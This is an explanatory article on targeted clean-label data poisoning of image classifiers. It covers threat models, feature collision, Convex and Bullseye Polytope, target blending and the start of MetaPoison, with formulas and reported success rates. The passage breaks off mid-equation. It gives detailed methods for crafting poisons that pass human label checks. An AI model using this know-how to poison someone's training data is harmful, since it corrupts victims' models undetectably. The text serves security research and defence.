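# Targeted data poisoning of image classifiers with correctly labelled images

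## What the attacker may change and what counts as success

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model makes errors that suit them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked a system that generated signatures of computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. These early attacks degraded the whole model. Targeted clean-label poisoning aims to make an image classifier misclassify only one image that the attacker picks beforehand, using training images that all look normal and have correct labels.

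For example, a company might train a classifier to sort small photographs into ten classes, including frogs and airplanes. An attacker takes some ordinary frog pictures, changes their pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and lets the company collect them. The person labelling the pictures correctly marks each one "frog". After training, the classifier recognises frogs, airplanes and ships about as well as it would have otherwise, but it classifies one particular, unaltered photograph of an airplane as a frog. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) ran a version of this attack with frogs and airplanes in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*.

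The airplane photograph is the *target*, the specific test image that the attacker wants misclassified and does not alter. An ordinary frog picture is a *base image*, and the same picture after the attacker's alteration, as it enters the training set, is a *poison*. Frog is the *poison class*: the poisons carry its label, and the attacker wants the target to fall into it. (The phrase "target class" is common in the literature and a nuisance, since some papers mean the airplanes by it and others the frogs.)

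Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a public collection of photographs. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes, and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, which makes 3,072 values per image. The *pixel bound*, written ε, is the most the attacker may change any one of these values. A common choice is ε = 8, which lets a value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image by up to ε at once.

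The *poison budget* is the number of poisons, or their share of the training set. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) usually allows 1%, or 500 images on CIFAR-10. If the poison class is frogs and all 500 come from it, one frog picture in ten is a poison. On the much larger ImageNet, the attack in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) worked with a budget of 0.1% at ε = 8.

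The pixel bound is a proxy for the attacker's real requirement, that a person still sees a frog, but meeting the bound doesn't guarantee this. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt several published "clean-label" attacks and found poisons with obvious distortions. One method, which penalised large changes but set no hard limit, made a cat unrecognisable. Another, with a bound of 25.5, covered an airplane in noise. Human inspection is still a weak check. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons with altered content but intact labels.

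An attack *succeeds* if the victim's trained classifier assigns the target to the poison class. Assigning it to any other wrong class is an error but doesn't count as a success. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) uses this criterion, as do Shafahi and Xu. The *success rate* is the share of trials that succeed, but papers define a trial differently. For networks with random starting weights, Xu and colleagues train the victim eight times for each pairing of a target with a poison class. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead draw a new target, poison class and set of base images for each of 100 trials. A 50% success rate in the first design can mean that the attack on a single target succeeds in half of the training runs, while in the second it might mean that the attack always succeeds on half of the targets and never on the rest.

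### Other attacks on classifiers

The best-known attack on image classifiers targets a model that has already been trained. The attacker alters the test image, again by a small amount, until the classifier gets it wrong. The altered image is called an *adversarial example*, and the method is called evasion. Poisoning suits an attacker who can reach the training data but not the test image. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where people can't wear the odd accessories that fool such systems.

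In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker puts a trigger into some training images and later puts the same trigger on any test image that the classifier should get wrong. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic case, a traffic-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a yellow sticker on them. A backdoor attack requires more access than targeted poisoning because the attacker must also alter test images, but the attacker need not know in advance which images to attack. Some backdoor attacks also use correctly labelled training images, so the term "clean-label" alone does not distinguish them from targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger.

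*Label flipping* changes an image's label but not the image. This makes targeted poisoning easy, because the attacker can put the airplane image itself into the training set under the label "frog", and the network will memorise it. NIST explains that researchers therefore mostly study targeted poisoning on the assumption that the attacker cannot change labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies the opposite case, in which the attacker may flip labels but not change the inputs. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of attack with two bounds, one on the change to each input and one on the change to its label. The label bound is zero for clean-label poisoning, and the input bound is zero for label flipping.

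*Availability attacks* are meant to ruin the model's accuracy on all inputs. The victim can usually spot them because the standard performance figures drop. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 result in which an attacker who controlled 3% of the training set reduced the victim's test accuracy by 11%, even under strong defences.

Targeted poisoning produces no such drop. Before deployment, the victim measures accuracy on held-out images, and in a test set of 10,000, one more wrong answer lowers the score by a hundredth of a percentage point. Outside an experiment, the target will probably not be in the victim's test set. Geiping and colleagues imagine a luggage-security system that passes every check and appears to work until it classifies the attacker's suitcase as safe. Side effects on other images can be small too. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked each of 1,099 test images in turn, in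 a task with two classes (dogs and fish), accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points and by 0.4 at worst. The average loss is about two of the 1,099 images, including the target.

### How a classifier learns from its images

A neural network for images is a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, the *weights*. All layers but the last make up the *feature extractor*, which turns an image's pixel values into a list of numbers, its *features*. Images of similar things tend to have features that are close together. InceptionV3, the network in the dog-and-fish experiment, produces 2,048 features per image. For each class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If we treat the features as coordinates in a space, the last layer divides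 that space into classes with flat boundaries.

The *loss* measures how wrong the network is on an image. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the image's label. If the network gives a frog picture a 90% probability of being a frog, the loss is about 0.1; at 1%, the loss is about 4.6.

Training lowers the loss by many small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of training images and works out the *gradient*, that is, for every weight, how fast the loss rises when that weight rises. It then moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction. In symbols, step $t$ is

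$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{|B|} \sum_{(x,y)\in B} \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(x,\theta^{(t-1)}),\,y\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights together, $B$ is the batch, $|B|$ is the number of images in it, $\alpha$ is the step size, $x$ and $y$ are an image and its label, $F$ is the network's output, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Every image in the batch, poisoned or not, adds one term to the sum, and a poison can affect the classifier only through its term. The attacker chooses the poison's pixels so that this term pushes the weights in a direction that helps the attack.

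The effect of those pushes depends on which weights the victim trains. In *fixed-extractor training*, the victim takes a feature extractor pre-trained on other data, leaves it unchanged, and trains only a new last layer. Xu and colleagues, for example, take a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and fit a last layer to 250 images from each CIFAR-10 class. The features of a poison then stay fixed during training, and an attacker who has the same extractor can compute them beforehand. In *fine-tuning of all layers*, the victim also starts from pre-trained weights but trains every layer, so the features of the poisons change during training. *Training from scratch* starts every layer from random values, so the attacker has no ready-made extractor to use. Papers often use "end-to-end" for both of the last two cases. The end-to-end experiments of Shafahi and colleagues,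 for example, began from pre-trained weights.

### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

The attacker wants to find the best possible poisons, but "best" depends on a classifier that does not exist until the victim has trained it. So the problem has one optimisation inside another. In the form that Geiping and colleagues use, for a single target, it reads

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta^*(\Delta)),\,y_p\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

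The right-hand part describes ordinary training. The victim has $N$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and the attacker adds $\Delta_i$ to the pixels of image $i$. $\Delta_i$ is zero for clean images, and for poisons each of its entries must lie between −ε and ε. The victim looks for the weights $\theta^*(\Delta)$ that give the lowest average loss, and these depend on the alterations. The left-hand part describes the attacker's goal, where $x_t$ is the target and $y_p$ is the label of the poison class. The attacker looks for small alterations such that a classifier with a low loss on the altered training set also has a low loss on the airplane under the label "frog".

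The attacker's objective has no term for preserving accuracy on other images. The victim's training preserves that accuracy because nearly all of the training images are clean and all are correctly labelled.

To improve a poison, the attacker has to know how changing one pixel changes the outer loss, and the pixel affects that loss only through $\theta^*$. This is manageable for some simple models. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, review early attacks on support vector machines and linear regression that depend on an exact solution of the inner problem. Deep networks have no such solution. The attacker would have to differentiate through the training run, which in the setting of Huang and colleagues means roughly 100,000 gradient steps, each of which depends on the one before. This would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and numerical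 errors would grow along the way.

Even with unlimited computing power, an attacker could not be sure of success, because a deep network's final weights depend on its random starting values and the random order of the batches, which the attacker does not know. Poisons that solve the problem perfectly for one training run may do little in the next. When Huang and colleagues computed poisons on a single network of their own, the poisons fitted that network at that moment of its training and failed on freshly initialised ones.

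Sosnin and colleagues obtained exact results for small linear models, with the starting weights and the order of the data fixed in advance. They wrote an entire training run, including the gradient steps, as one mixed-integer program, a kind of optimisation problem for which solvers can prove that they have found the best answer. Attacks on realistic networks replace the nested problem with an easier one, such as feature collision, which moves the poisons' features close to the target's, or gradient matching, which aligns the poisons' gradients with the target's gradient under the wrong label.

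### What the attacker knows

In every version of the threat model, the attacker has the target image when computing the poisons, because the formula uses $x_t$. The other assumptions vary widely, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing them. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing about the system, and grey-box for anything in between.

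Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and its weights but not the victim's other training images. This is plausible for a fixed extractor, because many developers build on the same few public networks. In Geiping and colleagues' setup, the attacker knows the architecture but not the starting weights, the order of the batches, or the random crops and flips (data augmentation) that victims commonly apply to their images. Xu and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the clean training set and the training scheme, because they want to measure the strongest threat a defender could face. Sosnin and colleagues' exact calculation assumes the attacker knows even the random starting values. No outsider could learn these in practice, but the assumption makes sense for a worst-case guarantee.

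An attacker who cannot see the victim's model can train a *surrogate model* instead. Cinà and colleagues describe an attacker who gathers data of the same kind as the victim's, trains a network on it, computes the poisons against that network and relies on them to work on the victim's network too. The poisons are often less effective on the victim's network. Xu and colleagues describe a severe drop in performance and say this is why they study the white-box case.

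## Poisoning a classifier built on a fixed feature extractor

In fixed-extractor training, a poison's features never change, so an attacker who has the extractor only needs to predict how they will affect a linear classifier. This makes the nested problem much easier. Shafahi and colleagues used this in a 2018 attack called *feature collision*. The attacker makes a picture that looks like a frog but has almost the same features as the target airplane, and the victim trains on it with the label "frog".

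### Computing the poison

Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of an image $x$, $x_t$ for the target and $x_b$ for the base image. The poison $x_p$ is the solution of

$$x_p = \arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2 .$$

Each term is a sum of squared differences. The feature term is small when the poison's features are close to the target's, and the pixel term is small when its pixels are close to the base image's, so that a person still sees a frog. β sets the balance between them. If β is too low, traces of the airplane may show in the picture, and if it is too high, the features stay too far from the target's. Both terms can be small at once because deep networks react strongly to small, coordinated changes in many pixels.

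The attacker starts from the base image and alternates two steps:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda\,\nabla_x \|\phi(x_{i-1})-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2, \qquad x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, x_b}{1+\lambda\beta}.$$

The expression on the left is a gradient step of size λ. It works like an ordinary training step, but changes the pixels of one picture instead of the network's weights. The expression on the right pulls the new picture back towards the base image by taking a weighted average of the two. If λβ is 0.1 and the gradient step has moved a pixel from 100 to 111, the average brings it back to (111 + 10)/1.1 = 110. Shafahi and colleagues repeated both steps up to 1,000 times. They stopped early if the features came within 3 units of the target's, a threshold they took from the smallest distance between any two training images.

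The pixel term discourages large changes but puts no hard limit on any single pixel. To enforce such a limit, the attacker drops the term and clips the picture after every gradient step, by resetting any pixel value that differs from the base image by more than ε to the nearest allowed value.

For either version, the attacker needs only the extractor, the target and one picture of a frog.

### Why retraining moves the target as well

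If the victim had trained the last layer only on clean images, the classifier would classify the poison as an airplane, because the last layer receives only the features, and the poison's features are those of an airplane. So the poison is an adversarial example for the clean classifier, and adding it to the training set with its correct label trains the classifier to label it correctly.

The correction spills over to the target. Early in training, the poison has a low probability of being a frog and therefore a high loss. With cross-entropy loss, the poison's term in a training step adds

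$$\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\,(1-q)\,\phi(x_p)$$

to the last layer's weights for "frog", where $q$ is the probability of "frog" that the classifier currently gives the poison. This raises the frog score of any other image $x$ in proportion to the product $\phi(x_p)\cdot\phi(x)$. The target has nearly the same features as the poison, so its frog score rises by nearly the same amount. The target is not in the training set, so no term in the sum corrects its score directly. Only clean airplanes with similar features hold it back.

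In an example with two features, the clean classifier's boundary is the vertical line through the origin, with frogs on the right and airplanes on the left. The target at (−1, 2) and the poison at (−0.9, 2) are both on the airplane side, but the poison is labelled "frog", so training has to move the boundary to fit it. If the boundary turns anticlockwise around the origin by an angle θ, its upper half leans to the left and crosses the line y = 2 at x = −2 tan θ.

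At a turn of 25 degrees, the crossing is at −0.93, between the two points. The poison is now on the frog side, but the target is still classified as an airplane, so the attack fails. At 30 degrees, the crossing is at −1.15, and both points are on the frog side. The poison changes sides at 24.2 degrees and the target at 26.6. A victim who stopped training as soon as the classifier classified the poison correctly would avoid the attack, but training normally continues because the loss on the poison keeps falling as its frog probability rises.

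How far must the boundary go? Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, give a condition: the distance from the poison to the target must be smaller than the poison's *margin*, its distance from the boundary after training. To derive it for two classes, let $w$ be the unit vector perpendicular to the trained boundary, pointing to the frog side, and let $s(z)=w\cdot z+b$ be the signed distance of a point $z$ from the boundary, positive for frogs. If the poison's margin is $m=s(\phi(x_p))$, then

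$$s(\phi(x_t)) = m + w\cdot\big(\phi(x_t)-\phi(x_p)\big)\ \geq\ m-\|\phi(x_t)-\phi(x_p)\|.$$

The inequality holds because moving a point by some distance brings it closer to the boundary by at most that distance. If the distance between poison and target is below $m$, the right-hand side is positive, so the classifier labels the target a frog. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each boundary of the frog region.

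In the example, the two points are 0.1 apart. After a 30-degree turn, the poison's margin is 0.22, which is larger than that distance, so the condition holds. After 25 degrees the margin is 0.03, and the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because at 26.8 degrees the margin is slightly below 0.1 and the target is already on the other side of the boundary. The attacker controls the distance, but the margin depends on how the victim trains and which clean images lie nearby.

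### The dog-and-fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, pre-trained on ImageNet, with a new last layer trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. For each of 1,099 targets (698 dogs and 401 fish), they computed a single poison from an image of the other class, added it to the 1,800 clean images and trained the last layer from random initial values. All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The poisoned classifiers assigned the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, so most of the targets ended up far from the decision boundary.

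On average, the attack turned the boundary 23 degrees from that of a classifier trained on clean data. This angle can't be compared with the 30 degrees in the example, because that figure depends on where two invented points lie. Most of the turn happened in the first *epoch*, the first pass through the training data, which suggests that the attack does not need the victim to train for long. With ε = 2, the success rate was still 100%.

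One poisoned image among 1,801 training examples had this much effect partly because the classifier had more weights than examples. A two-class classifier on InceptionV3 has 2,048 weights, one per feature. Fitting 1,801 examples means solving 1,801 equations, and a system with more unknowns than equations usually has many exact solutions. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the classifier is certain to fit every training image, including the poison, as long as no image occurs twice. Strictly, this requires a stronger condition, that no feature vector is a linear combination of the others. In the experiments, however, the training loss fell almost to zero and the classifiers got every training image right.

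For the attack to work, the classifier must fit the poison, and the target must lie close enough to the poison to be misclassified with it. A classifier with this many weights could in principle separate the two if the target were also in the training set with its true label. If the victim has many more images than features, the classifier is not guaranteed to fit the poison, and Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. They did reach 100% on a task with cats as a third class, using 100 randomly chosen targets and 2,700 clean images. They count 2,048 weights per class for this task, or 6,144 in total, and argue that extra classes can even help the attacker by adding weights. That count overstates how easily the classifier can fit the training images, since each image must also get the right score for every class.

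The experiment repeated a task that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had used for an earlier attack. An *influence function* estimates how a model would change if one of its training examples changed, without training the model again. For a training image $x_i$ and the target, the quantity of interest is

$$-\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_x\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i),$$

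where each loss is taken under the image's true label. It is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor gives the effect of each pixel of the training image on that image's gradient. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse turns a change in the gradient into a change in the trained weights. The factor on the left turns that into a change in the target's loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the target's loss, retrains the last layer and repeats, 100 times in Koh and Liang's experiment.

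The clean classifier labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering one training image per target flipped the prediction for 335 of these (57%). Altering two per target flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

The 57% and 100% figures are not strictly comparable. Koh and Liang altered an image that was already in the training set, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added one. The pixel limits may also have differed. Koh and Liang required the altered image to keep the same 8-bit representation as the original. Taken literally, this means that saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the alteration. Shafahi and colleagues took the limit to be ε = 2. However, feature collision has a clear practical advantage because it does not require the victim's training set. Koh and Liang's attacker needs that set to compute $H$ and to retrain after every step.

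Koh and Liang's alterations moved a training image by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when both were measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when both were measured in InceptionV3's features. They found that the attack moves the training image in a direction in which the clean images vary little, so few of them counteract the classifier's overfitting in that direction. They expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

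### Why a collision seldom carries over to another extractor

All of this assumes the attacker has the victim's extractor. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists needing access to the victim model as the attack's main drawback. An attacker without it must compute the poison on a surrogate, and two extractors give the same images different features, even if they were trained on the same data. The poison has airplane features on the surrogate because the attacker adjusted thousands of pixels to that network's weights. On another network, the same changes may leave the picture with ordinary frog features. Since it is also labelled "frog", there is then no reason to expect the boundary to move.

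One obvious remedy is to make the poison collide with the target on several surrogates at once, in the hope that it will then do so on an unseen network too. Zhu and colleagues tried this with $m$ surrogates and $k$ poisons, minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})-\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2},$$

where $\phi^{(i)}$ is the extractor of surrogate $i$ and $x_p^{(j)}$ is poison $j$. The denominator prevents a network with large feature values from dominating the sum.

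But a collision is hard to achieve, because every entry in the poison's feature vector has to match the corresponding entry for the target. That puts hundreds or thousands of constraints on one picture, and each additional surrogate adds as many again. Often the only way to satisfy them is to make the poison look like the target. When Zhu and colleagues altered pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, the fish's tail was visible in one poison and almost the whole fish in another, which a person checking labels would notice. The poisons still transferred badly, and the method's success rate never exceeded 50% against victims with networks the attacker had not seen, or had seen only with different weights.

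### Surrounding the target with several poisons

Zhu and colleagues' own attack, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, so no poison has to coincide with the target there. The *convex polytope* of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. If the target's features lie in the polytope of the poisons' features, every linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to the poison class also assigns the target to that class.

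The proof is short. Suppose the target's features are the weighted average $\sum_j c_j\,\phi(x_p^{(j)})$. The signed distance $s$ from a flat boundary is linear, and the weights add up to one, so

$$s(\phi(x_t))=\sum_j c_j\, s(\phi(x_p^{(j)})).$$

If every poison has a positive value, so does the target. With more than two classes, the same holds at each boundary of the poison class. The converse is also true. If the target lies outside the polytope, a flat boundary between the target and the closest point of the polytope, at right angles to the line joining them, has all the poisons on one side and the target on the other. Some linear classifier therefore fits the poisons and still classifies the target correctly.

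If two poisons, at (−0.6, 1.6) and (−1.4, 2.4), replace the single one in the two-feature example, the target at (−1, 2) is exactly halfway between them. Each is 0.57 from the target, more than five times as far as the colliding poison was. A boundary that turns around the origin has to turn just over 30 degrees to put both on the frog side, compared with 24.2 degrees for the single poison. But no straight boundary can put both on the frog side and leave the target out, because the target lies between them. With the single poison, a turn of 25 degrees put the poison on the frog side and left the target out.

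Write $t_i$ for the target's features on surrogate $i$, and $p_{ij}$ for the features of poison $j$ on the same surrogate. To find suitable poisons, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\text{weights } c_{ij},\ \text{poisons}}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|t_i-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,p_{ij}\big\|^2}{\|t_i\|^2}$$

with each set of weights non-negative and adding up to one, and with each poison within the pixel bound of its base image. The weights may differ from one surrogate to the next, because the target only has to lie somewhere in the polytope on each network. The computation alternates between finding the best weights for the current poisons and taking one gradient step on the pixels, followed by clipping. It runs for up to 4,000 rounds.

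On an unseen extractor, the target will often fall slightly outside the polytope. The margin argument still applies, with the nearest point of the polytope in place of the poison. A small miss does not stop the attack if that point is closer to the target than to the boundary. Zhu and colleagues expect better transfer because the region in which the target can safely land is larger around a whole polytope than around a single poison.

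The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 with 18 surrogates, covering six architectures, each trained three times with different rates of *dropout*. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. The attacker left it on while computing the poisons, so each round used slightly different networks without needing more memory. The attacker altered five pictures of ships, with a generous pixel bound of ε = 25.5, so that the victim would classify one picture of a frog as a ship. The victim trained a last layer on 500 images, so the poisoning budget was 1%. Over 50 frogs, each attacked separately, the success rate was near or above 50% against most of the eight victim networks. Six of these networks shared an architecture with a surrogate but had different weights, and two had architectures the attacker had not used.

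The attacker in this test had no access to the victim's network, but the conditions otherwise favoured the attacker. The surrogates and the victim's extractor had learned from the same 48,000 images. Zhu and colleagues also chose training settings that made the victim overfit the 500 images. They consider this sensible for a victim, because a network's accuracy on new images often keeps improving after the training loss has levelled off. When they trained the surrogates and the victim on separate halves of the data, the attack still succeeded on some targets, and more often against large networks than small ones.

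### Placing the target in the middle

In Convex Polytope, the loss reaches zero as soon as the target enters the polytope. Nothing moves it further in, so it tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference between extractors can put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, solved this by fixing all the weights at $1/k$:

$$\min_{\text{poisons}}\ \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\|t_i-\bar p_i\|^2}{\|t_i\|^2},\qquad \bar p_i=\frac{p_{i1}+\dots+p_{ik}}{k}.$$

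Now the loss is zero only when, on every surrogate, the average $\bar p_i$ of the poisons' features equals the target's features $t_i$. The formula resembles the one for a collision with several poisons, but this condition is much weaker. The two poisons at (−0.6, 1.6) and (−1.4, 2.4) average exactly to the target, although neither is close to it.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether the centring was responsible for the improvement or any fixed weights would do, by comparing equal weights with nine sets of unequal ones. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, most clearly on architectures the attacker had not used. They measured evenness by entropy, which for five poisons reaches its maximum of 2.32 bits when all weights are equal. The weights that Convex Polytope finds averaged about 1.70 bits, equivalent to roughly three of the five poisons sharing all the weight equally.

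Fixing the weights also makes the attack much faster. Convex Polytope took roughly 17 hours to compute five poisons on a graphics card, about 15 of which went into searching for weights. The comparison below uses Zhu and colleagues' setting, with 18 surrogates, ε = 25.5 and eight victim networks.

| | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, 5 poisons, 800 rounds | 37.25% | 42.5% |
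| Success rate, 10 poisons, 800 rounds | 51.25% | 57.75% |
| Computing time, 5 poisons, 4,000 rounds | 1,002 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Computing time, 10 poisons, 800 rounds | 603 minutes | 7 minutes |

Bullseye Polytope is much faster than Convex Polytope but only modestly more successful. Adding poisons barely increases its computing time, so an attacker can use more of them. Its success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 57.75% with ten. The attacker can also average each poison's features over three random draws of dropout per round. This takes 88 minutes for 4,000 rounds and gives a success rate 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, averaged over the whole run.

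Larger pixel changes raise the success rate only up to a point. With five poisons, it was 4.5% at ε = 2.55, 33% at 7.65 and about 40% at 12.75, and it hardly changed beyond that, even at 76.5. Aghakhani and colleagues trace most failures to clean images in the victim's training set that belong to the target's true class and lie very close to the target in the victim's feature space. These images keep the target correctly classified, and they can also cause some of the poisons to be classified as the target's true class. After training, the victims assigned only about 84% of the poisons to their labelled class. The mathematical guarantee assumes 100%, so it often does not apply to an unseen extractor. Additional poisons help because they can outnumber the clean images around the target.

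The frog-and-ship task was slightly easier than average for the attacker. Across all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets each, the version with three dropout draws succeeded in 40.83% of cases, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships. It did much worse when the poison class was airplane or deer. Shared training data helped the attacker more. When the surrogates and the victim's extractor were trained on non-overlapping sets of images, the success rates of both polytope attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring barely helped.

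The gap between a known and an unknown extractor is widest in the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which gives the attacker one surrogate and 25 poisons at ε = 8. When the surrogate was the victim's own extractor, a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100, feature collision succeeded in 22% of trials, Convex Polytope in 33% and Bullseye Polytope in 85%. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the same poisons on a ResNet-18 with different weights, and the three rates fell to 6%, 7% and 10%. On four other architectures, no rate was above 9%. These low rates contrast sharply with the results from 18 surrogates, but the difference can't be attributed to the number of surrogates alone, because the pixel bound, the size of the victim's training set and the data used to train the extractor also differed.

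The 22% also gives context for the dog-and-fish result. In the 22% experiment, the attacker also knew the extractor, and had 25 poisons instead of one. But the victim had ten classes and 2,500 training images, more than the 512 features a ResNet-18 produces, so the last layer was not guaranteed to fit every poison.

### Tests on current image encoders

These results date from 2017 to 2021, and their extractors were small or are now old. Many developers today build classifiers on large general-purpose encoders such as CLIP, trained on images paired with captions, or DINOv2, trained on images without labels. No test of clean-label targeted poisoning against a frozen CLIP or DINOv2 encoder appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

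Recent studies still test feature collision and Bullseye Polytope in the older setting. Xu and colleagues run both attacks against their frozen CIFAR-100 network, much as in the 2021 benchmark. Han and colleagues use them on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet to test a method for finding poisons. These studies show that the attacks still work on small networks, but not how they would affect a much larger encoder.

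There are reasons to expect the attack to work on current encoders. It needs only an extractor that the attacker can download and differentiate, and many of these encoders are public. If the victim trains only a last layer on one of them, the attack is easier because the poison doesn't have to transfer between networks. It is still unclear how closely a poison within a small pixel bound can approach the target in the encoder's feature space, and how many clean images of the target's own class lie nearby. If the encoder groups each class more tightly than a small network does, the target may have more of these neighbours, which would help keep it correctly classified.

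Most research on poisoning and CLIP has studied other settings. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), the attacker tries to make CLIP misclassify one particular image by adding images with misleading captions to CLIP's pre-training data. The captions act as wrong labels, so the attack is not clean-label, and the encoder is not fixed. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) also attacks pre-training, through the text, and notes that image backdoors have received more attention than other forms of poisoning. The closest experiment is in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), where the victim adds a classification layer to CLIP's image encoder. But the attack is a backdoor, and the victim trains the encoder along with the new layer. A simple feature collision tends to fail in that setting because the poison's features move back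 among those of its own class.

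## Poisoning a network trained from scratch

When the victim trains every layer, the poisons' features change during training, so a poison that the attacker matched to the target's features beforehand may no longer match them. Shafahi and colleagues observed this in 2018 when they retrained all the layers of a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, that had already learned CIFAR-10. They trained it for ten epochs with one poison among the training images, a frog picture whose features coincided with those of a target airplane.

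After retraining, the poison's features lay among those of the other frogs, but the target's were still among those of the airplanes, so the attack failed. The last layer's decision boundary had rotated by only a fraction of a degree, compared with an average of 23 degrees in the dog-and-fish experiment.

The poison had airplane features because small changes to its pixels exploited flaws in the filters of the early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours. When the victim trains on this picture under the label "frog", it can reduce its loss by turning the last layer's boundary, which would also move the target to the frog side, or by changing the early filters until the poison's pixels no longer produce airplane features. With a fixed extractor, only the boundary can move. Here the filters changed instead, perhaps because this raised the loss on other images very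 little. Few clean images contain the pattern that the attacker added to the poison, whereas turning the boundary can put clean airplanes on the wrong side.

### Blending the target into the poisons

Shafahi and colleagues' remedy was to mix a faint copy of the target into each base image before computing the collision:

$$x_b \leftarrow \gamma\, x_t + (1-\gamma)\, x_b .$$

With γ = 0.3, the poison is a frog image with the airplane overlaid at 30% opacity. Filters that ignored the overlaid airplane shapes would also be worse at recognising airplanes. The attacker also makes many poisons from different frog images, so that no single correction to the filters separates all of them from the target.

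With 50 such poisons, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time for birds that the attacker wanted classified as dogs, and 53% of the time for randomly chosen airplanes that the attacker wanted classified as frogs. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and fell when the overlay was fainter. Leaving out the collision, the variety of base images or the overlay made the attack fail. In successful attacks, retraining moved the target's features in among those of the poison class and hardly moved the last layer's boundary.

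The overlay only loosely fits the idea of a clean-label attack, because at 30% opacity it can change a pixel value by up to 76, more than nine times the common bound of ε = 8. Shafahi and colleagues say that the overlay is often hard to notice on images as small as CIFAR-10's, although the frog images overlaid with airplanes looked more distorted than the dog images overlaid with birds.

Because their victim was pre-trained and used a very small step size, its features already resembled those for which the attacker computed the collision. An attacker can't rely on this resemblance when the network starts from random weights. When Huang and colleagues tried collision poisons on networks trained from scratch in 2020, the success rate was 0% at every poison budget.

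### Simulating the next training steps

Huang and colleagues' own attack, MetaPoison, returns to the nested problem that collisions avoid. The outer loss in that problem, the target's loss under the label "frog", is called the *adversarial loss*. Instead of differentiating through the whole training run, MetaPoison looks only two steps ahead:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0,\Delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_1,\Delta),$$

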